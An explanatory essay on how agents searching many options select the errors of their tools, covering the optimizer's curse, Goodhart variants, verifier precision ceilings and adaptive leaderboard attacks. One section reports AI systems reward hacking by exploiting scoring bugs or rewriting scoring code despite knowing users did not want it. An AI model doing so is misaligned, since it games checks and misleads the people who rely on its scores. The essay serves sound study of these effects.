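# How agents that search over many options come to select the errors of the tools they consult

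## Why a tool that is almost always right can mislead an agent that searches

People and computer programs use tools to answer many of their questions, including calculators, equation solvers, simulators, software test suites, programs that check mathematical proofs, and textbooks. They accept the answers without repeating the work, which is sensible for most purposes because good tools are rarely wrong. But when an agent (a person, an organisation or an AI system that chooses among options) uses the same tool to evaluate a great many options and keeps whichever one comes out best, errors that very rarely affect an ordinary question can determine which option it keeps.

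### A million designs and one wrong answer

Suppose a planner needs a design for a metal bracket. It generates a million designs, scores each with a calculator, and submits the one with the highest score. The calculator is wrong on one input in a million. Correct scores run from 0 to 100, but the error produces a score of 5,000.

On average, one of the million designs will get a false score. If the designs are independent draws, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent, and whenever that happens the planner submits a falsely scored design. A colleague who scored one random design with the same calculator would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a false score.

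The error in this example misled the planner because it raised the design's score by a large amount. If the fault had produced a score of zero instead, the planner would have lost one design among a million and never noticed. An error that added three points to a mediocre design would also have done no harm, because some correctly scored design would still have beaten it. Real tools make errors of many sizes in both directions, and a search for the highest score brings the large upward ones to the top.

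A tool is anything an agent consults for an answer without redoing the work itself. A candidate is one plan, design, program or proof that the agent considers and puts to the tool. A tool error is an input on which the tool's answer differs from the truth. Search pressure is how strongly the search selects, which we can measure by the number of candidates it compares or the fraction it keeps. The planner applies a lot of search pressure because it keeps one candidate in a million, while a householder who takes the cheaper of two quotes applies almost none.

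A tool's typical-case reliability is how often it is right on inputs drawn from a stated, ordinary distribution. Worst-case reliability is a guarantee that the tool is right on every input, however the agent chose that input. The planner's calculator has excellent typical-case reliability but no worst-case reliability.

### An error rate belongs to a distribution of inputs

The claim that a tool is "99.9999 percent reliable" is incomplete without a description of the inputs it covers. A flaw in Intel's Pentium processor, which became public in late 1994, shows why. The chip divided numbers using a lookup table that was missing five entries. For certain pairs of numbers, it reached a missing entry and returned a slightly wrong quotient. Intel estimated that this happened in one division in 9 billion and that an average user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years.

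That rate assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely to occur in a division. IBM (1994) tried numbers like those people put into spreadsheets, such as sums in dollars and cents, and estimated one error in 100 million divisions. The dangerous divisors contain a long run of ones in binary, and everyday arithmetic produces them quite often. For example, 3.0 is harmless when a user types it in, but the chip's result for 4.1 − 1.1 has the bad pattern. IBM also assumed 4.2 million divisions a day, where Intel had assumed 1,000, and so estimated one error every 24 days. The different inputs account for a factor of 90 in the gap between the two estimates, and the higher number of divisions accounts for the rest.

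In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt (2005) compared error rates for two sets of divisions on the same chip, with the same five gaps. For the first, he started with only the number 1, combined the results at random by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, and recorded about one faulty division in 4 million. For the second, he took whole numbers up to 100, subtracted one millionth from each and divided one by another. About one of these divisions in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million.

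No one chose the inputs in these tests by their results. A search does, so the distribution of inputs that the agent gives the tool differs from that of the one input on which it then acts. Over the planner's million queries, the calculator gives about one wrong answer, as advertised. But the planner chose the submitted design for its high score, not at random, and a wrong answer is one way to get a high score. Testing the calculator on more designs from the same generator would confirm its 99.9999 percent accuracy but would not reduce the risk to the submitted design.

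A worst-case guarantee removes this dependence. Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler devised a workaround for the Pentium in which software detects a divisor at risk and multiplies both numbers by a suitable constant before the chip divides them. According to Pratt, the chip then never performs an erroneous division. A planner could use it to evaluate any number of designs, however it chose them, without triggering that particular flaw.

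### Three routes to a tool error

The planner selects the error only because it scored well, with no information that it is an error. The same thing happens when a language model writes solutions to a mathematics problem until an automatic checker accepts one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the more attempts the model needed, the more likely the accepted solution is to be wrong. The paper assumes that the checker's false positive rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong solution, stays constant. But a language model that has failed on a problem many times probably cannot solve it, so correct solutions are scarce, while each further attempt is another chance for the checker to accept a wrong one. When human experts re-examined accepted solutions, they found that the share of false acceptances did rise with the number of attempts.

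Evidence of blind selection has to come from outcomes, because the agent's reasoning contains no thought about the error. An investigator can measure the winning candidate independently and see whether the gap between its score and its true value widens as the number of candidates grows. The remedies are mostly statistical, such as using a more accurate tool, considering fewer candidates or lowering the estimate for the winner.

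In adaptive search, earlier answers from the tool shape later queries. An engineer who alters a design slightly, sees the score rise and alters it further in the same direction is searching adaptively, and much optimisation software works the same way. Each answer then carries some information about the tool as well as the design, so a search can reach an error that a million independent draws would have missed. Computer scientists have studied this closely in linear sketches, which compress a long list of numbers into a short summary that a program can use to estimate properties such as the list's overall magnitude. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that no linear sketch stays accurate for this task when someone can choose inputs based on earlier answers. This need not involve an attacker. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026)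 points out that the usual guarantees assume inputs are independent of the tool's random choices, and that ordinary use inside a larger computation can break that assumption.

Detecting this route requires a record of the queries in order and, ideally, a comparison with an equal number of queries fixed in advance. Possible remedies are to run several independent copies of the sketch or to limit what each answer reveals about the random choices inside it. These methods do not carry over directly to a calculator with a fixed flaw, because it has no hidden random choices to protect.

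An agent knowingly exploits a tool error when it uses the error and recognizes it as one. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes AI systems that obtained impossibly high scores on test tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up. The systems showed awareness that users did not want this, and they disavowed such strategies when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports many further cases that look deliberate and premeditated, and cites a finding that 72 percent of such episodes include an explicit written rationale. A rationale shows that the system thought about the step, but does not necessarily show that it recognized an error. The same finding suggests that systems often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, and a system that sincerely believes this is not knowingly exploiting an error.

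Evidence for this route comes from what the agent writes, how it answers questions, and whether it behaves differently once told that the high score is a fault. Training and incentives are possible remedies here, as well as repairing the tool. Reducing the number of candidates does little, because an agent that knows where the error is needs only one. There is an innocent parallel in the history of the Pentium. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, noticed the flaw during a long computation about prime numbers. Tim Coe, a hardware designer, then built a model of the faulty division and used it to find much larger errors than Nicely had, including one in dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727.

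How easily an agent finds an error therefore depends on more than the tool. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* names two further factors, the searching system's computing resources and its information about the helper system it consults. That information can range from a rough idea of how evaluations work, to the ability to query the helper, to full access to the source code. The way an agent finds errors can also change during a single search. An agent may draw candidates at random, notice one odd score, refine that candidate step by step, and only then work out that the score is due to a bug. If it keeps the candidate after that, it is knowingly exploiting the error it first selected blindly, though the submitted design may be the same in either case.

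### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

Decision analysts call the statistical effect behind blind selection the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to receive less than that estimate, because picking the highest favors overestimates. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their illustration, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. *WingBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents search for better designs, applies the result to surrogates, which are approximations that take less computation than a full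 evaluation. Even if a surrogate's errors average zero over randomly chosen designs, it overestimates, on average, the design that the search keeps, and the overestimate grows with the number of designs screened and the spread of the errors.

Writing on British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The paper elaborates four variants that Scott Garrabrant had proposed earlier, not all of which describe tool errors.

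Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever an agent selects options using an imperfect proxy, because it then selects for noise as well as for the goal. Examples include the optimizer's curse, the planner's freak score of 5,000, and any search that uses a tool whose errors are scattered among the candidates without a pattern.

In extremal Goodhart, the search selects options from a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The proxy may have been a simplification that fitted well enough over the range people had observed, or the relationship itself may change, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design tolerance. This variant covers simulators and physical models used outside the conditions for which their makers tested them. It differs in practice from the regressional kind because the errors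 cluster, so a second candidate from the same region is likely to be wrong in the same way.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher alters grades so that they no longer measure learning. Selecting candidates by their scores does not change the tool, so tool errors in the strict sense are not causal Goodhart. Among METR's cases, a program that exploits a bug in the scoring code relies on a tool error, whereas one that rewrites the scoring code manipulates the measure.

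Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different goals, so it doesn't cover an agent that unknowingly selects an error made by its own calculator. It does apply when someone else supplies the candidates with the tool's weaknesses in mind. It also applies when the searching agent knowingly exploits a test's errors, because that agent is then an adversary to the people who set the task and rely on the test.

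*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force for tool errors, because Goodhart's regularities involved people who could respond to policy, and a calculator does not react to how it is used. The statistical definition of the regressional variant still applies, but it is little help in predicting how bad the result will be.

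Later formal work addresses that question through the tails of the distributions, which describe how often very large values occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results in which the outcome depends on whether extreme errors are more or less common than extreme true values. If extreme true values are more common, strong optimization remains useful, and the top-scoring candidate is still a good choice even though its score is too high. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to that of the true values, further optimization stops helping, and in the worst case it makes the true outcome worse. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that error and goal are independent and found that dependence does not change the effect when both tails are light. They also constructed an example with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed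 error in which over-optimization occurs. A tool that is exact on almost all inputs but very wrong on a few resembles the heavy-tailed case, so high average accuracy is weak evidence that an agent can safely rely on it in a search.

### Deliberation that relies on tools

The same mechanism affects reasoning. Suppose someone wants to leave a hard decision to a longer process of thought, carried out by herself over a year of study or by an AI system on her behalf. She needs a reason to trust the conclusion. But hardly anyone deliberates without outside help. She will use a solver whose code she has never read and a physics textbook whose derivations she has not repeated, and she will adopt any errors their answers contain.

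At a human pace, this seems tolerable. She asks a modest number of questions, and they come from her problem, regardless of which answers would look most attractive. A mistake in the textbook matters only if her problem leads her to that page. It is roughly enough for her that the textbook is reliable in typical cases, and long experience with textbooks gives her decent evidence that it is.

An agent might generate a hundred thousand plans, judge them using a physics textbook with a mistaken page, and keep the most convincing plan. If the mistake makes some worthless plan look excellent, plans that rely on that page have an advantage over those that don't, and one of them tends to win. This can happen even if each consultation of the textbook was reasonable on its own. The agent can often check a solver's answer by substituting it back into the problem, but to check the textbook it would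 have to derive the physics again. People disagree about whether a sensible reasoner would compare so many options, but one that does can't infer from the textbook's good record on ordinary questions that the winning plan is sound.

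## Probability theory on how search multiplies rare errors

The risk of selecting an error grows with the number of candidates, at a rate that depends on the kind of errors the tool makes and how the agent picks its winner. Different formulas apply to a calculator that is exact except for one rare fault, a simulator that is slightly wrong about everything, and a test suite that can only pass or fail a program. The results below assume blind selection from independent draws, so the agent does not use earlier scores to decide what to try next.

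### Rare errors that beat every correct score

Suppose that a fraction e of candidates get a false score, and that any false score is higher than any correct one. The winner is correctly scored only if all N candidates are. Each candidate is correctly scored with probability 1 − e, and because the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(the winner is a tool error) = 1 − (1 − e)^N

Suppose a tool gives each of N candidates a false score with probability e, independently of the others. While eN is well below 1, the risk of at least one false score is close to eN, so ten times as many candidates means about ten times the risk. The risk passes one half when N reaches about 0.69/e, then approaches certainty. A planner who wants to compare a million designs with at most a 1 percent risk needs a calculator that gives a false score to no more than about one design in 100 million.

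The table uses the bracket planner's calculator, with e equal to one in a million. The last column assumes that the designs' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and that the fault is equally likely to affect good and bad designs.

| Designs compared | Chance that the winner is a tool error | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.85 |
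| 100,000 | 9.5% | 95.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 68.4 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | 50.0 |

Searching more designs helps at first, because a larger set contains better ones. The average true value of the chosen design peaks at about 1,400 designs. Beyond that point, better designs add almost nothing, while the risk of selecting an error keeps rising. With ten million designs, the planner does no better than picking one at random.

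The formula counts only errors that raise a score. If half of a calculator's errors lower the score, e is half its error rate.

To be selected, a false score must also exceed the best correct score, which may rise as the search widens. Suppose correct scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 1,000 such scores is typically about 3.2, so a false score of 4 beats all of them 97 percent of the time. Among a million correct scores, about 32 exceed 4, so the same false score has practically no chance of winning. Widening the search therefore makes small errors less likely to be selected and large errors more likely. For a given search, e should be the fraction of candidates whose errors are large enough to win.

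Finally, the generator must propose some designs that the calculator gets wrong. If the calculator fails only on brackets thinner than a millimetre and the generator never proposes one, e is zero however many designs the planner compares. With the same calculator, e could be a thousand times higher for a generator that often proposes thin brackets than for one that rarely does.

The result also changes if many of the designs are near-copies of each other. Suppose the million designs come in 1,000 families of 1,000 variants each, and a fault affects either a whole family or none of it. The average number of false scores is still one, but the chance of finding at least one falls from 63 percent to 0.1 percent. When a fault does occur, 1,000 designs have false scores, so choosing the runner-up doesn't avoid the error.

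### Ordinary noise in every score

Many tools, including most cost estimates and coarse simulations, make small errors on every input rather than rare large ones. The optimizer's curse covers this case. Smith and Winkler's theorem shows that if every estimate is unbiased whatever the true values are, the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth no more than that estimate.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes two steps. Call the option that the agent chooses A, and the option that is truly best B. Then

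estimate(A) − value(A) ≥ estimate(A) − value(B) ≥ estimate(B) − value(B)

The first inequality holds because B is worth at least as much as A. The second holds because the agent chose A for having the highest estimate. The right side averages zero, since B is the best option regardless of the estimates and its estimate is unbiased. The left side, the overestimate for the chosen option, therefore averages at least zero, and it averages more than zero whenever noise sometimes leads the agent to choose something other than B.

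The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. In the example with three options all worth zero, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. It is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives about 3.2 for a thousand options and 4.9 for a million, so going from ten options to a million only roughly triples the overestimate. The same increase can turn a negligible risk of the freak fault into near certainty.

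Equal true values are the worst case, because the options' estimates then differ only by noise. In a correction to their original article, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the results for unequal true values after finding an error in the simulation model behind their published figures. With true values of −1, 0 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the agent picks the best option 73 percent of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first published. With gaps of 3 between the true values, the average overestimate is still 0.07.

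The effect of search depends on how much the errors differ between candidates. A simulator that adds ten points to every design exaggerates the winner's value but doesn't change the ranking. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's example of two equally good options. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and an agent that picks the higher estimate overestimates its choice by half the fixed amount on average. If the two errors are always the same, the average overestimate is zero.

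Noise is more dangerous when its size varies between options, because the search tends to select the options that the tool estimates least accurately. The essay *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, with noise of $2 in their estimates, and the other five are worth −$20 each, with noise of $100. If the noise is normally distributed, an agent that takes the highest estimate picks one of the losing actions about 90 percent of the time, which the tool's average accuracy would not show.

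### How much of a winning score is real

In practice, candidates differ in quality as well as in measurement error. If 1,000 candidates have independent true values and errors, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their scores (true value plus error) have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. On average, the best of 1,000 normal draws is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6.

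True value and error have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of the winning score. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's true value averages about 2.3, compared with 3.24 if the tool were exact and zero if the choice were random. With a million candidates, the winning score rises to about 6.9 and the winner's true value to 3.4. In general, the share of the winning score that comes from true value is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, that share is only a tenth, and the winner among 1,000 candidates has a true value of about 1.0.

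In this model the agent should still choose the top-scoring candidate, and a wider search still helps, but the agent would be wrong to believe that candidate's score. Smith and Winkler propose discounting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which the section "Discounting winners, searching less and adding a second tool" discusses.

### When errors have heavy tails

That reassuring result depends on the normal distribution. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain it by asking which combination of true value and error is most likely to produce a very high score. Normal distributions fall off so fast that each additional unit reduces the probability by a larger factor than the one before. Of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 percent are also at least 5 above it. A very high score therefore most likely combines a moderately large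 true value with a moderately large error.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare, but far less rare than in a light-tailed one. Formally, the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. An error of at least 1,001 is then almost as likely as one of at least 1,000. A very high score comes almost entirely from either the option's true value or the error, and it comes from the error if the error has the heavier tail.

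*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves results for both cases. It assumes that a candidate's true value V and the tool's error X are independent, and that the agent keeps only candidates whose score V + X is at least t.

- **Heavy-tailed error.** As t rises, the average true value of the kept candidates returns to the average over all candidates. The selection ends up achieving nothing. The theorem requires X to be subexponential, which means that a sum of two independent errors exceeds a high level about twice as often as one error does. It also requires the tail of V to be lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t.
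- **Light-tailed error.** If the ratio of P(X > t + 1) to P(X > t) falls to zero, as it does for normal errors, the average true value of the kept candidates grows without limit. This holds for any V that has a finite mean and no upper bound.

In the heavy-tailed proof, a candidate with true value v passes the threshold t only if its error is at least t − v. If t is 1,000, a candidate worth 2 needs an error of at least 998, and a candidate worth 0 needs one of at least 1,000. Under a heavy tail, these two errors are about equally likely, so the better candidate has almost no advantage. The proof also shows that candidates good enough to pass without a large error are too rare to affect the average.

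Suppose true values are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error exceeds x in a fraction 1/x² of candidates, for every x of at least 1. Keeping roughly the top fifth of scores gives an average true value of a little over 0.8. The average falls to about 0.65 for the top 8 percent and to 0.02 for the top one in 10,000, where an exact tool would give nearly 4. Moderate search therefore helps, but harder search removes almost all of the benefit, much as in the table for the bracket planner.

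Both theorems assume that the error is independent of the true value, and it is not enough for errors to be unbiased and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The tool scores candidates worth more than 1 or less than −1 exactly, but adds unbiased normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of the rest. The highest scores come from candidates in this middle range, because large positive noise is much more common than very high true value. However high the agent sets its threshold, the average true value of the candidates it keeps stays below 1, whereas with an exact tool that average would grow without limit as the threshold rose.

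Independence is also doubtful for real plans. Thomas and Kwa expect that complicated or heavily optimized plans will tend to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate. They note exceptions, such as formal proofs, which are easy to check however good they are.

An agent rarely knows the tail of its tool's error distribution. A tool with finitely many possible inputs cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, so Kwa and colleagues count its error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it over that range. They also note that random sampling is an inefficient way to probe the extreme tail. A test on a thousand inputs will probably miss errors that occur once in a million, but those errors can determine what a search over ten million candidates selects.

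### Tools that only accept or reject

A test suite or proof checker normally gives no score. The agent draws candidates until the tool accepts one, and submits it. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, τ the probability that the tool accepts a correct candidate, and f the false positive rate. On any one draw,

a = τp is the probability that the candidate is correct and accepted,

s = τp + f(1 − p) is the probability that the candidate is accepted, whether or not it is correct.

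The agent succeeds on draw k if the tool rejects the first k − 1 candidates and the next one is both correct and accepted. This has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding up the chances for every draw from 1 to N gives a geometric series:

P(success) = a + (1 − s)a + … + (1 − s)^(N−1) a = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same formula for an agent that draws all N candidates and submits a randomly chosen accepted one. This is equivalent to putting the candidates in random order and submitting the first accepted one.

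The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that the tool accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. This share is the precision ceiling, and more sampling cannot raise it because it does not depend on N.

The next table shows the ceiling for a tool with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent that never rejects a correct candidate. The last column shows what the agent would achieve if the tool also never accepted a wrong one.

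| Candidates drawn | Success if 1% are correct | Success if 0.01% are correct | Success if 0.01% are correct and the tool is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 61% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 9.1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 9.1% | over 99.99% |

The same tool has a ceiling of 91 percent on one problem and 9 percent on the other. When the tool accepts a candidate, the odds that the candidate is correct rise by a factor of τ/f, which is 1,000 for this tool. If correct candidates are much rarer than one in a thousand, most accepted candidates are still wrong. To reach a ceiling of 99 percent when only 0.01 percent of candidates are correct, the tool would need a false positive rate of about one in a million.

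False positives shorten the search, so the agent will not notice a delay that could reveal the problem. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent that draws until the tool accepts needs 1/s draws on average, where s is the probability that the tool accepts a draw. When 0.01 percent of candidates are correct, that is about 909 draws, compared with 10,000 with a perfect tool. The false positives therefore make the search look about eleven times as efficient as it should.

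The ceiling is also hard to see in small trials. Iyengar proves that a tool's false positives lower the success rate by at most N times the false positive rate, where N is the number of candidates. With ten candidates and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the loss is at most one percentage point. The section "Controlled experiments with imperfect tests and faulty calculators" covers measured ceilings.

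These results assume that, for a given task, the candidates are independent. Iyengar notes that duplicate or near-duplicate answers break this assumption and may bias the formula, especially when N is large.

### Why false acceptances build up across tasks

On a single task, an accepted candidate is as likely to be correct after a thousand rejections as after none. The draws are independent, so rejections do not change the mix of correct and wrong candidates still to come. A larger N makes the agent more likely to submit something, but does not make the submission less likely to be correct.

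An agent that works on many tasks gets a different result. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that the share of false positives on programming tasks rose with the number of attempts, and *Mining or Synthesis?* found the same on mathematics problems. The share rises because the agent solves the easy tasks early and makes all its later attempts on hard ones.

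In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, an agent uses the same tool, which has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and never rejects a correct candidate. Half of all candidates are correct on the 500 easy tasks, while the agent cannot produce a correct candidate on the 500 hard ones.

| Most draws allowed per task | Correct submissions | False submissions | Share of submissions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
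| 1 | 250 | 0.75 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 499 | 5.5 | 98.9% |
| 100 | 499.5 | 48 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 499.5 | 317 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 50% |

After about ten draws, further draws add almost no correct submissions. With a small limit on draws, the agent correctly reports failure on nearly all the hard tasks. Extra draws turn those reports into false successes. If a false submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, the net benefit falls from about 493 at ten draws to 183 at a thousand. Stroebl and colleagues argue more generally that when false positives do harm, the best number of attempts can be small even if attempts use no resources.

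The number of rejections is therefore evidence about the task. In this example, a candidate that the tool accepts on the first draw is correct 99.7 percent of the time. If the first acceptance comes on the eleventh draw, the candidate is wrong about two times in three. Someone who sees the accepted candidate but not the number of attempts cannot make that inference.

### Picking the top score instead of any accepted candidate

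An agent can use a scoring tool to accept or reject candidates by setting a passing mark and treating every candidate above it alike. This can change the outcome completely. Suppose an automatic marker grades answers from 0 to 10. Ten percent of the answers are correct and get 9. One in 1,000 is wrong but gets 10 because of a fault in the marker. The rest are wrong and get 2.

| Answers drawn | Success when the agent submits any answer that scores 9 or more | Success when the agent submits the top-scoring answer |
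|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.9% | 64.5% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | under 0.01% |

If the agent accepts any answer that scores above a passing mark, a faulty answer scored 10 has the same chance of being chosen as any answer scored 9, and correct answers outnumber faulty ones by a hundred to one. If the agent takes the top score instead, it chooses a single faulty 10 over any number of correct answers, and the formula for rare large errors applies again. Iyengar proves more generally that the success rate approaches the average precision of answers above the mark under the first rule, and the precision at the very top of the score range under the second.

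Whether taking the top score is more accurate than a language model's judgment depends on the tool. Iyengar found that taking the top score from one combined scoring system gave 86 to 93 percent correct answers on a set of mathematics problems, against about 81 percent when language models judged the answers. On a set of difficult science questions, the same system reached only about 43 percent, against 46 to 49 percent from a single judgment by a language model.

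Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out when drawing more candidates can make the top-scoring one worse. They use the tool's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct candidates that pass against the share of wrong candidates that pass as the passing mark changes. If every candidate is either right or wrong, more draws can do harm only if this curve is not concave. This means that candidates in some higher band of scores are less likely to be correct than those in a lower band, as when the marker's 10s were less trustworthy than the 9s. If the curve is concave, more draws never reduce the success rate, though it may still level off well below 100 percent.

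Raising the passing mark does not fix a scorer that is unreliable among its highest-scoring candidates. Dorner and colleagues prove that as an agent keeps raising the mark, its success rate approaches the same limit as it would if the agent took the top-scoring candidate. The slope of the ROC curve at the origin determines this limit, and only the highest-scoring candidates affect that slope.

A short trial reveals little about that region. In the marker example, the two methods differ by less than half a percentage point at ten answers and by 62 points at a thousand. Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any scoring tool whose long-run success is below 100 percent, and any number n of candidates, other possible tools match its results as closely as one likes in every search of up to n candidates, yet one of them has a long-run success of 0 percent and another of 100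 percent.

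## Theorems on tools that fail when each query depends on earlier answers

The formulas for blind selection do not cover adaptive search, which can reach an error far sooner even if the agent never suspects that one exists.

Suppose a bracket can have any of 20 optional features that do nothing for its strength, and the planner's calculator wrongly adds one point for each. The design with all 20 features has the largest error. Random sampling produces that design about once in a million draws. But a planner that has scored a plain bracket reaches it in 20 more queries if it adds the features one at a time and keeps each one that raises the score, because every addition looks like an improvement.

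### How random guesses can climb a leaderboard

In a machine learning competition, entrants predict labels that the organiser keeps hidden, such as whether each patient on a list will return to hospital. The organiser scores every submission on some of the hidden labels and posts the score on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard is a tool for estimating how accurate a set of predictions would be on new cases. It works well for predictions that the entrant fixed in advance: with 10,000 hidden labels, the standard error of a score is at most half a percentage point.

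*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that raises an entrant's score without any knowledge of the subject. If the 10,000 labels are coin flips, every method of prediction has a true accuracy of 50 percent. An entrant submits 1,000 vectors of random zeros and ones, then swaps the zeros and ones in each vector that scored below 50 percent, which turns a score of 49.6 percent into 50.4 percent. The entrant then takes a majority vote of the 1,000 vectors on each label and submits the result.

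The scores of random vectors differ from 50 percent by 0.4 percentage points on average, so after the swaps each vector agrees with the hidden labels about 50.4 percent of the time. On each label, an average of about 504 vectors vote correctly and 496 vote wrongly, a lead of 8 votes. The lead varies across labels with a standard deviation of about 32. The average lead is therefore a quarter of a standard deviation, which makes the majority correct on about 60 percent of the labels. The final submission gets that score on the leaderboard, but it would still be right only half the time on new labels.

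Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring vectors instead of swapping them. That leaves about 500 vectors in the vote and gives a score of about 57 percent.

With k vectors and n hidden labels, the average lead grows in proportion to k/√n and the chance variation in proportion to √k. Their ratio grows with √(k/n). As long as k is well below n, the swapping version gives

leaderboard score ≈ 1/2 + 0.32 × √(k/n)

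The table compares this with simply submitting the best of the random vectors, again for 10,000 hidden labels.

| Random vectors | Score of the best single vector | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 52.2% | 99.4% | 50% |

The best of k single vectors improves only with the square root of log k, as in the optimizer's curse. A random vector would score 60 percent about once in 10^89 attempts. The majority vote reaches that score with 1,001 submissions, and only the last depends on earlier scores.

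Rounding the scores gives little protection. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when the scores are off by as much as 1/√n, which is one percentage point here. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, rounded much less, to five decimal places. The entrant also does not need to know which labels the leaderboard uses. In a simulation with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000, the final submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

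An entrant could do something similar in good faith, since it is common to combine the predictors that scored best. Yet when Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, they found that overfitting had not noticeably inflated the public leaderboard scores. They suggest that many analysts use the score only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best, and so learn little about the hidden labels. The harm from an adaptive search therefore depends on how much information it extracts from the answers and how many queries it makes.

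### Reusing test data safely

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if the submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.01 allows only about 100 improvements, however many submissions the entrant makes. This limits how many different sequences of scores the entrant could see, and so how many different submissions could result from them. A large enough set of hidden labels will probably score all of those submissions accurately.

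The Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so the number of submissions has little effect on this bound. However, entrants get no score for a submission that doesn't beat their previous best, and the bound shrinks more slowly with extra data than the usual 1/√n.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addressed the wider problem of an analyst who repeatedly checks findings against the same holdout set, which is data reserved for testing. Its method, Thresholdout, compares the average of some quantity in the training data, which the analyst can see, with its average in the holdout data. If the two roughly agree, Thresholdout returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from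 a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise makes the procedure differentially private, which means changing any one record would barely alter the probability of any output. An analyst therefore cannot learn enough about individual holdout records to fit a finding to their quirks. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted findings grows no faster than the square of that size.

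For 1,000 queries, a budget of ten, errors below 10 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, the constants in the theorem give a holdout set of about 17 million records. If the analyst had fixed the same queries in advance, about 530 records would have been enough. Collecting 530 fresh records for every query would take 530,000. At these settings, Thresholdout's guarantee needs less data than fresh samples only above roughly 30,000 queries. These sample sizes suffice for the proof, and a smaller holdout set may work well in practice.

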